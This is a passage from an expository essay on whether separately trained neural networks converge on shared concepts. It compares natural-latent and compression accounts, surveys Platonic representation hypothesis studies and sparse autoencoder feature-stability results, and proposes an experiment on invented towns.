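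"Top half" is a pattern in the scoring rule. The rule defines a winning picture, and on a large board "black above, white below" is a far shorter description of that picture than a list of cells. A 6-by-6 board has about 69 billion possible winning pictures, and nearly all of them have no such short description, so a player would have to store the picture more or less cell by cell. Pressure to keep the description short would then produce no useful abstraction.

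The game refutes the claim that systems with the same view, environment and constraints will share abstractions whatever their goals. It also counts against a literal reading of Wentworth's remark about correct reasoning that takes little computation, because a short program can play perfectly with categories that are not natural latents of the board. Wentworth could reply that these categories describe what a player wants, not how the world works. But many human concepts, such as "weed" and "furniture", also depend on what people want, so that reply would exclude a lot of ordinary vocabulary from the hypothesis.

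The game cannot show that systems fail to converge on natural latents where they exist, because its board has no information that several parts share. Suppose instead that the board is much larger and that, at each reset, a coin toss sets the colour of each quarter before a few cells are flipped at random. The underlying colour of a quarter is then an approximate natural latent over large patches of that quarter, like the colour of a bar in the noisy bar code.

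Even then, the original players would have little reason to learn it, because they can see every cell and have far more time than they need. A perfect game on the 6-by-6 board takes at most 36 flips and 35 moves, and they have a million steps. If they could see only a few cells at a time and had to hurry, both would benefit from predicting the hidden cells, and knowing the colour of the quarter would help them do that despite their different goals. So a shared natural latent is useful only to a player that has something to predict, which is roughly what Wentworth's qualification about general-purpose ability is meant to ensure.

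### Two players on one board

Another commenter on the essay argues that the result depends on what we count as nature. If nature is only the board, all four categories are unnatural because they exist only in the players' goals, but if it includes the players, their categories are part of it. When both play on the same board, each needs to predict where the other will flip cells, so the first player has a reason to learn "inner square" and "outer rim". The commenter considers this a clear counterexample to the claim that systems need similar goals to share abstractions.

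The natural latent test supports the commenter. Suppose someone watches one player's games without knowing the player's goal. Every finished board shows the same winning picture, so the observer can learn it from any one board. Once the observer knows the picture, the boards provide no further information about one another. The picture is therefore an exact natural latent across games, and its black and white regions are the player's own categories. A category such as "top half", which was absent from the random board, appears in the finished board because the player acted on it.

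This kind of convergence is limited, because a player who never encounters the other player or its finished boards has no reason to learn its categories. But it may be common among AI systems, because language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and that text contains human categories, including those that serve only human purposes. A language model that uses the concept "weed" may have learned something about gardeners, so its agreement with us is weak evidence that plants divide up that way independently of human purposes.

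### What general-purpose players share

A defender could use Wentworth's qualification to dismiss any system that fails to converge as too narrow, but a theorem gives the qualification some independent support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices.

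Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We offer the agent two tasks. In one, it pulls the lever 50 times and succeeds if the door opens at most 20 times. In the other, it succeeds if the door opens more than 20 times. The agent's first action commits it to one task, and a competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to succeed at. We then repeat the offer with other thresholds. We can estimate how often the agent expects the lever to work from the threshold at which it switches tasks.

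If P is the true probability of an outcome, n is the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error in the extracted probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a probability of one half and an optimal agent, this comes to 0.1 for goals of 51 stages and 0.01 for goals of 5,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can learn nothing about these probabilities from choices aimed only at immediate outcomes, even when the agent makes them perfectly. The pixel game requires little more foresight, because although the score comes only at the end, a player can decide whether to flip a cell just by looking at its colour and position.

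The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the model an outsider can extract from a randomizing agent is less accurate. It also shows that competence at a much smaller range of goals is enough.

If two agents are this competent in the same environment, their predictions must be similar. The translation theorem assumes something close to this about Alice and Bob, but similar predictions don't guarantee the same concepts. A bare table of probabilities counts as a world model here, and two agents with nearly the same predictions can still have very different natural latents. An agent can also be competent without having learned about rare events.

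In a general version of the pixel game, each player must be ready for any of the 69 billion winning pictures. A player could take the winning picture as an input and compare it with the board one cell at a time. Every player could use this same short program, so generality does restore agreement. But the players might agree only on cells and colours, since none of them would need a standing concept of "top half".

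In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained real networks in a setting much like the game. The positions of 5,075 cities served as the board, and the goals were seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to questions about them, not the coordinates.

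Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities in different ways internally. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, while the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet. Networks that learned the same task from different random starting points also varied substantially, so the goal was not the only cause. Networks that learned two or three tasks arranged the cities much more similarly, even when they had no task in common. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, their average similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers Park examined.

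This favours Wentworth's view that breadth can make up for a difference in goals. But the networks were small and had the same design, and all seven tasks depended on where the cities were. The two scoring rules in the pixel game share no such hidden variable.

Agreement on existing cities also did not guarantee that a network would handle new ones the same way. Park added 100 invented cities to a network that had learned all seven tasks. When the network learned these cities through the distance task, it could not use them in the other tasks. Learning them through the angle task let it use them much more widely.

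### What each test predicts about AI systems

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross were not trying to predict what neural networks learn, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't determine it, so the predictions below are inferences from the two tests. The compression predictions assume that a learner keeps the information that most shortens the description of its training data per unit of memory. The natural latents predictions assume that a learner favours information it can recover from many separate parts of the world.

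- Memory: compression predicts that concepts will shift as systems get larger, because a system with more room can replace a rough summary with details. The natural latent test predicts that larger systems will use more of the same set.
- Tolerated error: compression predicts that concepts will become coarser by degrees as a system accepts more mistakes. The natural latent test predicts a discrete set, with few concepts in between.
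- Data mix: compression predicts that a concept will appear or disappear as its subject becomes more or less common in the training data. The natural latent test predicts little change as long as the same parts of the world still reveal the concept.
- Information found in only one place: compression predicts that systems will share it if it comes up often enough. The natural latent test predicts that they will diverge.

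There is good evidence that memory and data mix affect which facts a model stores. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text. Models with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, they recalled almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. With a fixed mix, recall jumped from near zero to over 60% once the models passed a certain size.

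Gu and colleagues compare a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model's capacity goes to whatever reduces its errors most, so it learns biographies only when they are common enough or the model is large enough. This is close to what we would expect from compression. Since limited capacity can produce an abrupt jump in what models learn, such a jump is not in itself evidence for a discrete set of natural abstractions.

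A defender of natural latents could reply that systems should differ on facts like an invented person's birthplace, because nothing else in the data reveals them. Testing that reply requires facts that are equally worth storing but appear in different numbers of places.

### An experiment to separate them

The two tests are hard to separate because they usually pick out the same facts. A fact that more parts reveal normally compresses the data more. The following design, also an inference from the two tests, would separate these two properties.

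Researchers could invent 10,000 towns and give each one several hidden facts, each with eight equally likely values. Twenty kinds of document, such as weather logs, bus timetables and menus, would describe the towns. Each fact would determine one word in exactly 100 documents about its town. Those documents would all be of one kind for a concentrated fact, five of each kind for a spread fact, and of two, five or ten kinds for other facts. A network that had stored a fact would save 3 bits on each of the 100 words, or 300 bits not counting the storage the fact takes up, however many kinds of document revealed it.

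The researchers would then train many networks on the full collection, varying their size, random starting point and additional tasks. For each fact, they would measure how many networks had learned it and how similarly those networks represented it. If only compression matters, the number of kinds of document a fact appears in should not affect the results, but if the natural latent test adds something, networks should agree more on facts spread across more kinds. As a check, they could hold the number of kinds fixed and vary the number of documents, which should have a large effect if compression matters.

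In the nearest precedent, *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks separately, giving each network in a pair a different input. They kept the number of features that determined the correct answer fixed and varied how many of those features appeared in both inputs. As more of them appeared in only one input, the highest similarity that the networks reached fell. The natural latent test predicts this, but a network cannot learn a feature that its input lacks, so differences between the inputs may explain much of the result. The proposed experiment would remove those differences by giving every network every document.

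The concentrated facts would also need to appear in as many different sentence templates as the spread ones. Otherwise, a difference caused by varied wording could look like an effect of the number of places. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models use a fact more flexibly after training on varied examples of it than after training on one repeated statement. *Facts in Stats* (2025) treats the number of sentence templates in which a fact appears as a separate variable.

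No control can settle what counts as a separate part of the training data. If each document is a part, then every fact appears in 100 parts, and the natural latent test no longer predicts any difference between concentrated and spread facts. The researchers would have to commit before training to treating each kind of document as a part. Otherwise, a defender of natural latents could switch to counting single documents after an unwelcome result. Even with that commitment, a negative result would count only against the idea that learners favour natural latents. The translation theorem would still hold for any two networks that met its conditions.

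## Similarity between whole neural networks

The experiment with invented towns would let researchers control exactly what networks have in common. Most existing evidence comes from less controlled comparisons. Researchers show the same inputs to networks that separate teams have already trained, then measure how similarly the networks organize those inputs.

A network turns each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers cannot compare two networks' vectors directly, because the lists may differ in length and the fifth number in one does not correspond to the fifth number in the other. Instead, they compare how each network relates the inputs to one another, such as whether both place a photograph of a spaniel near one of a terrier and far from one of a bridge.

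### Neighbours and distances

Most of these studies use one or both of two scores. Neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network, then measures how much the two lists have in common:

overlap = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in network A. The score is 1 if both networks give every input the same set of neighbours. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs.

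Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. Each network yields a table, K, of how similar it makes each pair. After centring the tables, researchers compare them with a formula that works like a correlation:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

The two scores can disagree. If every distance in network B were the square root of the matching distance in network A, each input would have the same neighbours in both networks and the overlap would be 1, but CKA would be lower.

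*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes even more permissive scores, which ignore every reversible linear change to the networks' vectors. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, such a score generally cannot tell two networks apart. Assessing a claim that networks converge therefore requires specifying which differences count.

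### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside, and images and text correspond to those shadows.

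Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that did well on more tasks in a standard visual benchmark were more similar to one another. They then took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

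The highest score was about 0.16, so the networks agreed on about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

They suggest three pressures that could cause convergence:

- Many tasks. Fewer representations can handle a hundred tasks than ten, so networks that have to do more have fewer ways to differ. Park's city networks behaved like this.
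- Capacity. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- Simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple fits. Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger as networks grow.

They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealized world. The world is a series of separate events, and each kind of data relabels the events one-to-one. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

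PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events, a and b, occur together than they would by chance. Relabelling the events doesn't change how often they occur together, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on words end up with the same similarities between events.

Under these assumptions, the event is an exact natural latent between its picture and its description, because each corresponds one-to-one with the event. The proof therefore assumes the redundancy condition and does not explain why real data would satisfy it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions contain different information, and suggest that the shared information may limit how similar the networks can become.

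### Correcting for chance

CKA gives unrelated networks a positive score, and the score rises as their vectors spread over more dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.1 on average if each used 100 effective dimensions, and about 0.4 if each used 400. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they can look more similar for this reason alone. They also have more layers, which creates more chances for a high score by luck, because researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other.

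Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures. They recalculated the best match for each shuffle and used a high value from the shuffled results as the new zero. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85.

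Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Their correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the new zero depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence on distances is still an open question.

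They also found that the trends can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing networks. In the middle layers of another family, BLOOMZ, the correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. The correlation between size and CKA was 0.70 with clipping and −1.00 without it. This is a serious problem for any claim that larger networks converge, because researchers choose whether to clip, and here that choice reversed both trends.

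### A larger set of pictures

If a set contains only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red hatchback may be a lorry, because nothing else in the set is closer. Two networks can then have the same nearest neighbour just by recognizing vehicles. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be another car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

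In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the set from 1,024 to 15 million items. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models therefore shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though this is still about 12,000 times the overlap expected by chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the set, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

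Part of this fall is expected, because matching ten neighbours out of millions is a much finer test than matching ten out of a thousand. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate set of photographs. As the set grew, overlap fell steeply between vision and language models, more slowly between pairs of vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. So networks that receive the same kind of data share fine distinctions that a vision model and a language model do not.

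Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in 55 language models. Among models stronger than those in the 2024 study, overlap with vision levelled off when the researchers ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but continued to rise somewhat when they ranked them by text prediction or common sense.

Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Longer captions increased the measured similarity between vision and language models, but only up to between 100 and 250 words. With detailed captions, the CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the CKA between pairs of vision models. A stricter score, which compares the order of all the distances, reached only 51–58%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

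### Translating without a dictionary

A more direct test is whether one network's vectors can be translated into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and similar tools use to compare passages by meaning. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models, with no passage in common, and learns to translate between them using only the shapes of the two clouds of points.

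Vec2vec sends vectors from both models through a shared intermediate space. Training rewards translations that a second network cannot distinguish from real vectors of the target model. It also requires that a vector translated to the other model's space and back return to its starting point, and that vectors for similar passages stay similar. When Jha and colleagues removed parts of this training, accuracy for the pair of models they tested dropped to almost zero.

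They then translated vectors for new passages and checked how often the correct target was the closest of 8,192 candidates. Random guessing would almost never succeed. These are some of the results:

| Translation | Shared base model | Correct with no translation | Correct with vec2vec | Correct on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | no | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | no | 0% | 95% | 8% |
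| GTR to E5 | no | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to E5 | yes | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| GTE to Stella | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows are strong evidence of shared structure, because matching only a few neighbours would not be enough to line up two whole spaces. Jha and colleagues propose the strong Platonic representation hypothesis, which claims that such translations can be learned. They limit it to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, so it is narrower than the original hypothesis in that respect.

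Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and most of its translations between unrelated models were much less accurate on medical records. The method was also unreliable with CLIP, a model trained to match captions to images. The correct target was the closest match for 72% of translations from CLIP to Granite, but for almost none of those between CLIP and GTE.

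The last two rows of the table call for caution because GTE, E5 and Stella all build on an older language model called BERT, and their vectors were already similar enough to match without any translation. Agreement between them reflects their common origin more than it reflects the world.

### The same world or the same data?

A broader problem is that the networks and their data have common origins. People photograph things they find worth photographing, frame them in conventional ways, and write about the same things. If a vision model and a language model both group cars together, this may be because people photograph and describe cars as a group. Collections of web pages, encyclopedia articles and captioned pictures also overlap heavily, so they are not independent samples of the world. Most of the networks also have similar designs, and their training favours similar kinds of solution.

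On this view, the networks converge on a selection from the world that people made at a human scale, and networks trained on other data might converge on something else. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the selection, but people would still influence it because they design the instruments and decide where to point them.

The Wikipedia test is especially open to this objection. Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026) that the test's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, answers that vision and language models align because they are "both shadows of the same world".

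Isola and the sceptics could both be right about the same data. People group cars together partly because cars resemble one another, so a human-made dataset can transmit a real pattern. But it can also transmit a category that depends on human purposes, such as "weed", and we cannot tell the two apart from a similarity score. The best way to answer the objection is to use data that people did not select or describe in everyday terms.

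### Galaxies and molecules

Some of this data comes from astronomy. A telescope image shows a galaxy's shape and colour, while a spectrum records how much light the galaxy emits at each wavelength. The two share almost no surface features, but both depend on the galaxy's stars, gas and dust.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models on matched observations of galaxies. Most were trained on ordinary photographs, but one was trained on galaxy spectra instead. After correcting for chance, they found that models that encoded more about a galaxy's mass, distance and star formation also had more similar neighbours. This also held between images and spectra. They found no such relationship with CKA.

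This is the best reply to the objection about shared data, because nobody wrote captions that made the images resemble the spectra. Humans still played some role, since astronomers chose the instruments and the galaxies, and most of the image models used features learned from photographs.

Later work limits what can be concluded from the shared neighbours. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) found significant neighbour overlap in all 139 comparisons, which covered 36 models. After accounting for model design and vector length, they found that larger models did not agree more. They also trained a linear formula to predict a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from a network's vectors. On new galaxies from the same telescope, the formula explained about half the variation in redshift. On vectors for another telescope's images of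 the same galaxies, it did worse in every case than guessing the average redshift.

The information may still have been present despite that failure. If a change of telescope shifted all the vectors in one direction, the galaxies would keep their neighbours but the formula would give the wrong answers. In these comparisons, the same network usually processed both telescopes' images, so even one network can store the same quantity in incompatible ways when the images come from different telescopes. The neighbour overlap also barely changed after Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so what the two sets of vectors share is mostly something other than those three quantities.

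In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the vectors from 22 models and compressed them into one. The combined vector outperformed every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxy properties and shapes. They treat each model as a noisy view of a common structure, like the receivers that each picked up a hidden bit with errors. But combining models would also help if each had captured different information. Performance improved when the model designs were more varied, which fits either explanation.

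Chemistry models show more clearly what drives agreement. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, and others took the 3D positions of its atoms. Some pairs of these models agreed more closely, on a score based on neighbours, than the best pairs of vision and language models. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more similar it was to the best model.

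Edamadaka and colleagues note that for the small molecules in their test, the string contains most of the relevant information in the atomic positions. Protein models agreed across data types nearly twice as much as the best cases for small molecules. A protein's sequence largely determines its folded shape. Related proteins also tend to resemble each other in both sequence and shape, which makes shared neighbours easier to find.

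But the chemistry results also support the objection about shared data. Training data affected the representations more than design did. Two versions of the MACE model had very similar designs, but the one trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including the other MACE. And when Edamadaka and colleagues gave unfamiliar molecules to the models trained on materials, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. On measures that compare whole representations, the models were more similar for these molecules than for familiar materials. Networks can therefore have similar representations because they all leave out the same information.

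### Compression or shared information?

Huh and colleagues' simplicity pressure is a compression explanation, in which networks become similar when they find the same short description of their data. The natural latent explanation is that networks become similar by learning information they can recover from many separate places, such as a picture and its caption.

Compression and redundancy explain the agreement on broad categories equally well. Knowing that a scene contains a car saves many bits in describing either the picture or the caption, and an observer can recover that fact from either one. Both explanations can also account for why string and position models of molecules agree more than vision and language models do. When inputs have more in common, learners have more of the same information to compress, and more information satisfies the redundancy condition. The vec2vec results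 don't favor either explanation, since all the text models were trained on similar text with similar goals.

The clearest evidence for a simplicity pressure comes from very small networks. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress each input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. All the best solutions keep the same information, but they can stretch and skew it in different ways. With ordinary training, each network kept a distortion set by its random starting point, and none of the 48 pairs of networks passed the tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any dataset size. Adding a penalty on large weights made the networks agree reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples.

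Compression acted through both the narrow layer, which determined what information the networks kept, and the penalty, which determined how they arranged it. But starting from very small weights had much the same effect as the penalty, so an explicit preference for simplicity was not necessary. In larger networks trained on 250,000 computer-generated images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without the penalty, which contradicted Shi and colleagues' prediction.

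Agreement on fine detail also seems at first to favour compression. Two vision models agree about a car's pose, which most captions don't mention. If the parts are the picture and the caption, the pose fails the redundancy condition, yet the networks share it. A defender of natural latents could reasonably reply that the parts should be patches of the picture, since many patches reveal which way the car is facing. But this reply relies on choosing the parts after seeing the result. Compression can explain, without any such choice, why two learners with similar pictures keep the same details.

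The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues observed could have occurred because the stronger language models had already extracted most of the information that captions and pictures share. This explanation would fit Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' finding that shared information limits similarity, but neither the explanation nor the finding would rule out compression.

The similarity scores also depend on how each network arranges the data, which neither test fixes. For example, one register of the houses on a street might number them in order, while another gives each a random code. Anyone with a key can translate perfectly between the two, but only the first gives neighbouring houses nearby numbers. The translation theorem guarantees at most that such a key exists, so two networks could share a natural latent exactly and still score badly on neighbour overlap or CKA. Two equally short descriptions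 of the data could also arrange it differently.

A low score therefore doesn't refute either test, because neither implies a high score. The scores also average over everything the networks represent, so an overlap of 0.16 could come from two networks that share a few concepts exactly or many concepts roughly.

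## Single concepts found in separately trained models

Two networks can arrange their inputs identically and still use different concepts. Suppose one network stores each pupil's verbal and mathematical ability, v and m, while another stores the pupil's general ability and leaning towards verbal work, g and t. Plotting the pupils by g and t instead of v and m only rotates and flips the plot, so the distances between pupils stay the same. Neighbour overlap and CKA would both be 1, although no quantity in one network matches a quantity in the other. To test whether networks share concepts, researchers need a way to pick out single concepts inside each one.

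### How a sparse autoencoder works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites several studies that found similar neurons in separate networks. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity as a few active features out of many.

Suppose a language model represents each word of a text by a vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 16,384 features, each with its own direction in the space of these vectors. Its first half, the encoder, scores every feature and keeps only the 64 highest scores. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the 64 directions in proportion to their scores:

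x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the active features i

Here zᵢ is the score of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring x̂ close to the original vector x. Researchers then infer a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might be active on adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

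This is lossy compression. At 8 bits per number, the original vector takes 6,144 bits. Naming 64 active features out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits, and their scores take another 512. The new description is therefore less than a fifth as long, not counting the dictionary, which all the vectors share. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with these settings on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recovered about 89% of the variation in its vectors.

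The features an autoencoder learns depend on the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, which whoever trains it chooses. They also depend on the random seed that sets the starting values for training.

### One network, many dictionaries

If two autoencoders find different features in the same network, the disagreement must come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this disagreement by changing only the random seed. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions would reach only about 0.15, so chance would explain few of the matches.

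Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network really uses.

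Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which features recur across runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, and stable ones more often to phrases and grammatical roles.

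The unstable features covered much the same region of space from run to run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in all sorts of directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This is the psychologists' problem again, since the data determine the plane but not which axes to draw in it.

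As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost all the stable features disappeared, yet automatic descriptions of what the remaining features responded to could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the network.

The share of stable features also depends on how much error the observer tolerates. Allowing 80 active features instead of 32 raised the variation recovered from GPT-2 from 86% to 90%, but reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. An older design, which penalizes total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, reached 81% stability but recovered only 83% of the variation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop when they trained three autoencoders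 with 8,192 features each on Pythia 70M. The stable share of the dictionary was 64% with 64 active features, but only 3% with 256. Most features were rarely or never active with 256, but even among those in use, only about 16% were stable.

### Larger dictionaries

A small dictionary's feature for a broad concept often splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, as one would expect if compression alone shaped the features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that many features nevertheless persist.

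They suppose that a network builds its activity from a fixed set of basic features, or "atoms", and that only a few are active at once. An autoencoder with room for m features should then find the most common atoms first and add rarer ones as m grows. Let pᵢ be how often atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these frequencies for all the atoms beyond the m most common. Under some assumptions about the data, Peng and colleagues prove that the autoencoder will find atom i whenever:

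pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. Their example is someone who usually sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree by itself would then take an awkward phrase like "the tree-and-pavement thing without the pavement". So separate words are more efficient if the two things sometimes appear apart.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two text embedding models, using dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also saw splitting reverse as dictionaries grew. In the smallest dictionary, one feature responded to text beginning with "a", including 96% of the cases beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent responded to only 24% of those cases, because a separate "ab" feature covered the rest. In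 the largest dictionaries, a general "a" feature returned. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so splitting may mostly come from too tight a limit on active features.

These results and Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries have a smaller share of their features in common can both hold, because a smaller share of a much larger dictionary can still be a larger number of features. Peng and colleagues also found that the share of features that matched across seeds fell as the dictionaries grew, from 91.8% to 54.5%.

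| Source | Network | Features in dictionary | What changed | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | seed | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | seed | 64% in all three runs (64 active), 3% (256 active) |
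| Peng and colleagues | two embedding models | 4,096 | dictionary size | about 70% in all larger sizes |
| Peng and colleagues | two embedding models | 16,384 | text used to train the autoencoder | 26–59% |

For the last row, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, matched at most 15% of its directions, and usually about 1%. Similar text alone therefore doesn't explain the overlap between the autoencoders. But every row compares dictionaries for the same network, so none of these figures shows that two networks share a concept.

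When the data have this kind of structure, a learner with more memory can keep its common concepts and add rarer ones, as the natural latent test also predicts. Compression therefore does not always make concepts shift as memory grows.

The dependence on frequency fits compression better. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports work from 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found that whether a chemical element had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. In a dictionary with about 12 million features in use, a concept had an even chance of having a feature if its frequency was slightly below one in 12 million. It isn't clear how much of this comes from Claude's training text and how much from the very similar text used to train the autoencoder. A network can also represent a rare element that the dictionary is too small to include.

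### One dictionary for several models

To compare two networks, researchers could train an autoencoder on each and look for features that are active on the same texts. If few features matched, the result would be hard to interpret, because two autoencoders trained on the same network also learn some different features. Training a single autoencoder on both networks avoids this problem.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used one numbered list of features for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary recovered 96.6% as much variation as separate autoencoders did. When each model selected its own 128 features for a piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

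However, the training encourages this agreement by making all four models use the same active features at every step and rewarding features that let one model's activity reconstruct another's. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their best answer is to freeze the dictionary and attach new models. Hunyuan 1.8B, which came out after they had trained the dictionary, did slightly better with the frozen features than with its own autoencoder. But its encoder for the frozen features learned partly by copying the features the original models had selected, so this test isn't fully independent either.

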